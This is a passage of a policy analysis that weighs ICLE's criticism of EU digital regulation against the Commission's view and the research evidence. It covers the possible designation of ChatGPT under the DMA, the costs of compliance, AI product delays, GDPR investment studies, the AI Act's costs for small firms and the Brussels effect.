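ChatGPT is an obvious candidate. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU. That is more than three times the DMA's usual threshold, although the figure was reported under another law, which counts users differently. OpenAI would normally also need enough business users, such as shops that reach customers through ChatGPT.

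After designation, OpenAI would have six months to comply. For someone who plans a holiday with ChatGPT, the main duties would work like this:

- OpenAI would need her consent to combine her conversations with personal data from its other services.
- She could have her chat history sent to a rival assistant, continuously and free of charge.
- If OpenAI ran a hotel-booking service, ChatGPT could not rank it above similar services from other companies.
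- OpenAI could not use private data from hotels that sell through ChatGPT to compete with them.
- Other developers could ask for the same access to ChatGPT's features that OpenAI gives its own services.

OpenAI would also have to publish a yearly compliance report, tell the Commission about planned acquisitions and submit an audited description of how it profiles consumers.

ICLE's worry about rigid rules is most convincing for the ranking duty. A search page can show two booking services side by side, but when an assistant recommends one hotel, it would be hard to prove that the choice was neutral. The duty to transfer chat histories is easier to defend because it would protect the easy switching that Manne and his co-signatories cite as a reason to leave the market alone.

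On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online safety and transparency. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, commission independent audits and share data. The designation imposes none of the DMA duties listed above.

### What compliance costs

According to ICLE's response, the Commission originally forecast compliance costs of roughly €10 million a year for all gatekeepers together. That is about €1.4 million for each of the seven. The companies themselves describe far larger burdens:

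- Amazon said its costs were "multiple orders of magnitude" above the forecast.
- Meta reported that more than 11,000 employees had taken part and that the work had taken nearly 600,000 engineering hours.
- Google said about 3,000 people had worked full-time for two years on a single article of the law.
- Apple spoke of "hundreds of thousands of hours".

All these figures come from regulated companies, which made most of the claims at public workshops on their compliance, and ICLE cites no independent check. Still, the forecast was almost certainly much too low, because exaggeration can't easily explain a gap this large. At an assumed €100 an hour, Meta's engineering time would have cost about €60 million. Over three years, that is €20 million a year, twice the forecast for all seven companies.

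The European Commission replies in its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), a report on the DMA's first years, that it took these costs into account when it proposed the law. It expects them to fall as companies design products with the rules in mind, and it points out that only gatekeepers have to comply. The report gives no new cost estimate, which is a serious omission after such a poor forecast.

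ICLE also cites a much larger estimate by Cennamo and colleagues, who project that European service companies could lose up to €114 billion in revenue. That figure is the top of a very wide range, with the estimate for retailers alone running from €4.4 billion to €59 billion. Much of the projected loss comes from less precise advertising, which has little to do with whether the DMA should cover AI assistants.

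### Which law delayed which product

Manne and his co-signatories say the DMA has held back AI products in Europe. The cases they list vary a good deal, and the last column of this table contains an assessment of ICLE's evidence.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Was the DMA the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | Arrived about six months late | Yes, by Apple's account: Apple blamed the duty to give rivals equal access |
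| Gemini mobile apps | Google left out the EU and the UK at the May 2024 launch | Doubtful, since the DMA doesn't apply in the UK |
| AI Overviews (AI summaries in Google Search) | Arrived after nine months, in eight member states | Possibly: Google Search has DMA duties, but ICLE quotes no statement from Google blaming them |
| Meta AI | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 | Mainly no: the Irish privacy regulator had asked for a delay |
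| Meta's multimodal AI | Meta withheld it in July 2024, though the UK and Brazil had it | Unclear: Meta cited regulatory uncertainty |

ICLE admits that privacy law seems to have been the main reason for the Meta AI pause and argues that overlapping EU rules have a combined effect. That is plausible, but it is a criticism of EU digital law in general, and repealing the DMA would not have removed the Irish regulator's objection.

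Even in Apple's case, the DMA did not forbid the launch. It required Apple to open certain features to rivals, and Apple chose to wait, citing privacy and security. European customers still went without the product. The same dispute returned in 2026, when Apple's new AI version of Siri was delayed. Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) said the delay made the DMA "a consumer issue".

### The Commission's reply and its decisions in 2026

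Commission staff think AI markets could close to new competitors early. In their working document, they say that several layers of the AI industry resemble older digital markets, with strong economies of scale, network effects and companies that own several stages of production. Independent AI companies often depend on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for computing. People who answered the consultation added that gatekeepers build their own AI into products that people already use, and that data from those products could strengthen the gatekeepers' position. No category in the DMA covers chips, which leaves a gap in applying it to AI.

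The Commission also maintains that the DMA helps innovation by opening closed systems. It reports that more than 40 companies, mostly small ones, have built on the new rights to transfer data, and that Microsoft now lets users assign the Copilot key on their keyboards to another company's AI. These changes are real, but they don't show that consumers have better or cheaper services. Manne and his co-signatories had complained that the DMA has no clear measure of success. The Commission partly concedes this by listing a possible framework for assessing the law's impact among its future tasks.

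The review, published on 28 April 2026, concluded that the DMA was fit for purpose and needed no amendment. According to the questions and answers in the European Commission's *DMA Review*, the law already covers an AI feature that is an integral part of a designated service, such as Google Search. If the feature is a separate service, the Commission has to decide whether to designate it.

The DMA already lists cloud computing among the services it can regulate. In June 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should come under the law, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon and Microsoft Cloud Businesses Could Face Greater EU Regulation* (2026). The two services miss the DMA's numerical thresholds but are the largest in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

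On 16 July the Commission issued two binding decisions on Google. According to Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026), Google must give other companies' assistants the same access to Android features as Gemini by June 2027. It must also share anonymised search data with rivals by the end of 2026. Both decisions apply existing duties to services the Commission had already designated. In ICLE's response, Manne and his co-signatories had accepted that the DMA could reach AI in this way, but warned that opening up an operating system can create security risks.

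Competition law has not been obviously slower than the DMA. In December 2025, the Commission opened a case against Meta's policy of keeping rival AI providers off WhatsApp, and by mid-April 2026 it had sent Meta a second set of charges on possible emergency measures. The Google decisions came just under six months after proceedings opened, but rival assistants may wait almost another year for equal access to Android.

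According to the organisers' summary of a May 2025 event in Paris, Manne said that the DMA and antitrust law should be seen as complementary. The September response also describes them as complementary, but questions whether the DMA adds enough to justify its cost. The Commission calls them complementary too, but it and Manne disagree over which should come first when a market is new.

The order to share search data will test Manne and Auer's original argument. If they are right that having the most data matters little, Google's rivals should gain little from it. But a poor result could also be due to Google's method of anonymising search records, which rivals have complained makes the data useless.

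## Do European digital rules hold back innovation, and do they spread abroad?

The GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, probably reduced investment in young European technology companies, at least for a year or so. There is much less evidence about the AI Act, partly because its duties for high-risk uses don't apply yet. ICLE therefore argues by analogy. Its 2025 white paper, *A Europe Fit for the Age of Startups*, reviews research on the GDPR and warns that the EU's newer digital laws could do similar damage.

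### Three studies of the GDPR

The best of these studies, summarised in Jia, Jin and Wagman's *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021), compares venture capital deals in technology in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR. It measures the change in the EU against the US change over the same period, to remove the effect of any worldwide boom or slump. The number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US.

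That fall is relative to the US, so Europe may have lost far fewer deals than the figure suggests. In an invented example, both regions start with 100 deals a month, then Europe falls to 96 while the US rises to 130. Europe is about 26% behind the US, although it has lost only four deals a month.

The comparison works only if investment in the two regions would have followed the same trend without the GDPR. Jia and colleagues found no noticeable difference in the trends before the EU passed the law in 2016. Their explanation also fits the fall of about 31% for companies that depend heavily on data, reported in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a release from the study's publisher, INFORMS. But the GDPR may have affected the US too, which would weaken the comparison. An investor who moves a deal from Paris to Boston lowers the European count and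 raises the American one, so the comparison counts that deal twice. This could matter, because foreign investors pulled back from Europe more than domestic ones did. Jin, Leccese and colleagues also found that American investors led fewer European deals, in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025).

The study of apps has more dramatic results but a weaker design. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left around the time the GDPR took effect, and the arrival of new apps fell by 47.2%. But they had no control group. When they looked for one, they found that 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared in the following year, compared with 37.7% to 50% for six countries outside the EU. They infer that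 the GDPR affected developers everywhere, which is possible because it applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, but the numbers would look the same if something else had removed the apps.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think something other than the GDPR drove out the apps. Google began its first large purge of outdated apps in 2018, and the Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no similar collapse. This is a serious objection to the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of apps. Whatever the cause, the apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage.

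The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to other causes. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved on Apple's store, where Google's purge can't have been the cause. They also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR probably deterred some new apps, but a before-and-after comparison doesn't reliably show how many.

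In the third study, *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) examined the outside companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and video. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites as a visitor in France would see them. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the biggest ones, especially Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

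By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared overall, although advertising suppliers were still 6.3% more concentrated than before. ICLE's account of the study includes the 17% rise but not the reversal. The law could still have done harm, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and might have added more without it. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the reversal may have happened because websites stopped worrying about being fined.

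### Whether the results carry over to the AI Act

ICLE's analogy holds only if the AI Act raises costs for a similar share of companies, and in similar ways. The GDPR covers almost any company with customers, while the AI Act's heavy duties cover only some AI. If those duties reached one AI startup in ten and reduced deals among those startups by 26%, total deals would fall by only 2.6%, unless investors also avoided the other startups.

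The GDPR also restricted advertising, which many companies sold. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen under their new arrangements. The AI Act has no comparable effect on advertising. It also lets the smallest companies meet some duties in a simplified way.

The findings about uncertainty carry over to the AI Act much better. Jia and colleagues suggest that investors held back partly because it was unclear how national authorities would enforce the GDPR, and the AI Act also relies on national authorities, as well as on technical standards that are late. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* describes healthcare providers who delay buying AI tools that write up patient visits, even though such tools could count as low-risk. Websites' preference for large suppliers may also have a parallel in AI, if companies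 choose models from developers with big legal departments. Still, Jia and colleagues warn that their results are difficult to generalise even to privacy laws elsewhere.

There is a little direct evidence. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compares approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings and venture funding before and after the EU announced the Act. It found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that one dataset showed a difference between EU and non-EU averages. Healthcare already had strict product rules, so AI startups in other sectors may have reacted more strongly.

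A survey reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* gives ICLE more support. A third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% said they had not. Most of the changes concerned data handling and safety checks. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were not yet in force, so at least some of this burden must come from other laws or from early preparation.

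### What the AI Act costs a small company

In December 2021, Barczentewicz and Mueller argued that a narrower definition of AI would make the Act cost Europe less. The best-known cost figure comes from earlier work by the same think tank, the Center for Data Innovation. Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

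Mueller's figures drew on a study for the Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and CEPS researchers objected to how he used it. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains that the study put the cost of compliance at up to 17% of spending on an AI system. The €31 billion total seems to apply that rate to all AI investment in Europe, whereas CEPS assumed that only 10% of systems would bear the cost. Correcting this alone reduces the total to about €3 billion. Even that is too high if companies already do some of what the Act requires, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

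CEPS is defending its own work, but its correction is right because the heavy duties never applied to all AI. The 10% share is an assumption, and CEPS accepts that the final costs could be higher or lower. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson also criticise the Commission's analysis.

Even if the total cost is low, a few companies can bear a heavy burden. A hypothetical company with 20 employees and €2 million in yearly revenue sells exam-marking software, which is a high-risk use. It spent €200,000 building the software and has no quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. The table uses CEPS's figures and assumes that the 17% doesn't already include the cost of the quality management system.

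| Cost over five years | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a quality management system | €193,000 | €330,000 |
| Running it, at €71,400 a year | €357,000 | €357,000 |
| Other requirements, at 17% of €200,000 | €34,000 | €34,000 |
| Total | €584,000 | €721,000 |
| Average per year, as a share of revenue | 5.8% | 7.2% |

For many small companies, 6% or 7% of revenue is their entire profit. A competitor with €200 million in revenue and the same compliance costs would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue. ICLE is right that fixed compliance costs favour large companies, and this example supports the point better than the €31 billion figure does. But these figures are close to the worst case. A company that already has a quality system would pay much less, and a second product could share the same system.

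The large figure was still in use in March 2026, when the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, published an article headlined *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). If that figure comes from the 2021 estimate, CEPS's objections apply to it too.

### Why Europe has fewer large technology companies

ICLE's broader argument relies on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi reported that American companies receive 61% of the world's funding for AI startups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. He also found that almost 30% of the startups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of over $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the US.

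Draghi blamed regulation for part of this, and ICLE quotes his complaint that the EU keeps adding burdens that are "self-defeating for those in the digital sectors". ICLE adds that the Commission's impact assessments for the AI Act and other digital laws sometimes overlooked startups. It also points out that many founders hope to sell their company to a larger one. If the DMA makes such purchases less attractive, investors may put less money into European startups.

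But Draghi also listed expensive energy, fragmented capital markets and a shortage of venture capital. The 6% share shows that Europe is behind, but not how much of the gap is due to regulation rather than these other problems.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gives the main reply in her 2024 article "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation". She attributes America's lead to four advantages that have little to do with lax technology law:

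- American startups can raise more money, because the US has deeper capital markets and more venture capital.
- They can sell across one large market, while a European company has to deal with many languages and national laws.
- American insolvency law lets founders fail and start again, whereas many European countries have treated them more harshly.
- The US has been better at attracting skilled immigrants.

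The timing supports Bradford. According to Draghi, the gap between American and EU output widened from just over 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. The AI Act entered into force only a month before he published his report, so it can't have caused the gap he measured. Most of that period also came before the GDPR took effect, and Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants by then.

ICLE's Dirk Auer repeats much of Bradford's explanation in his December 2025 statement to Congress, *Written Testimony of Dirk Auer* (Auer, 2025). He says that European startups hit a "funding wall" and that engineers leave for better jobs in the US. He also argues that Europe's lack of a technology sector is perhaps the main cause of its harmful regulation, since politicians lose few votes by regulating foreign companies. If he is right, heavy regulation and a weak technology sector would appear together even if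 the regulation did no damage, so their correlation is poor evidence for ICLE's case.

The older causes Bradford cites can explain why Europe fell behind, but they don't show that new rules are harmless. A startup that already struggles to raise money is less able to pay for a quality system. Regulation also adds to the fragmentation she describes, because national authorities enforce the GDPR in different ways. The venture-capital study suggests that privacy law made a funding shortage somewhat worse. Still, repealing the AI Act is unlikely to close the gap, and the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) focuses instead on strengthening Europe's capital base.

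### How EU rules spread

Bradford also coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. This can happen when a company applies an EU rule worldwide because one version of its product is cheaper than two, or when another government copies the rule into its own law.

The company's choice depends on what separate versions would cost. Suppose maintaining a special version for Europe would cost €5 million a year. If following the EU rule everywhere would cost an extra €3 million, the company will sell one version. If it would cost an extra €20 million, the company will sell two versions or keep the product out of Europe.

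The GDPR had some effect outside the EU. The apps that disappeared from the German Play Store in 2018 also disappeared outside the EU, though Google's purge of apps may be the reason. But Johnson and colleagues found that websites used fewer suppliers for EU visitors than for other visitors, so many companies kept two versions of their sites.

The AI Act will probably have similarly mixed effects abroad. A developer tests and documents a large model once, so it has little reason to do that work only for Europe. But the maker of a hiring tool can switch on extra record-keeping for European customers alone. Apple and Meta have already held AI features back from Europe.

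Auer thinks the spread of EU rules is dangerous. He told Congress that the Brussels effect was becoming "a vector for regulatory stagnation". He argues that EU rules are protectionist in effect because they mostly burden successful American companies, and that governments copying them multiply the burden. He wants the US government to make such rules politically damaging for Brussels.

His complaint about protectionism fits the DMA much better than the AI Act, which applies equally to French and American developers. It is also hard to reconcile with ICLE's startup paper, which argues that EU digital rules may hurt small European companies most, because protectionism is usually meant to help domestic companies.

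Supporters of the rules want them to spread abroad. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), a report by the Spanish think tank Funcas, calls the Brussels effect one of Europe's core strengths in digital policy and warns that postponing parts of the AI Act would weaken it. The report also predicts that the Act will reduce Europe's dependence on American technology, but only if the EU reforms its capital markets.

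Jia and colleagues provide a better argument for a common standard, although they are often cited against regulation. They describe something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country can attract investment by keeping its privacy rules lax, even if all countries would be better off with strict ones. A shared standard would remove that incentive. It would also reduce the problem Auer raises of conflicting national rules, if governments copied the standard closely.

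So far they have copied EU privacy law more closely than EU AI law. Johnson and colleagues note that the GDPR became a model for Brazil, Japan, South Korea and several American states. The political scientist Ben Crum doubts that the AI Act will set a global standard, and the AI laws passed elsewhere mostly support him:

- South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's most. It has special duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring and lending, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. The AI Act's fines run to millions of euros.
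- Japan's 2025 law promotes AI development and has no penalties for companies.
- Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI decisions in 2024, but legislators postponed it the next year, before it had taken effect.

Auer's examples were mainly about competition law, where he said the EU's approach had reached Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Australia. When he testified, Japan had a law with fixed duties for smartphone platforms, but Brazil and Australia were still considering proposals. South Korea had restricted app stores' payment rules in 2021, a year before the EU adopted the DMA, so the spread of such rules can't be attributed entirely to the EU.

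Other governments have borrowed the AI Act's idea of sorting AI by risk more readily than its detailed duties and large fines. The Act has therefore spread less than Auer fears and Funcas hopes. The EU's delay of the high-risk duties until December 2027 will probably slow further copying, because no government can see how they work in practice before then.
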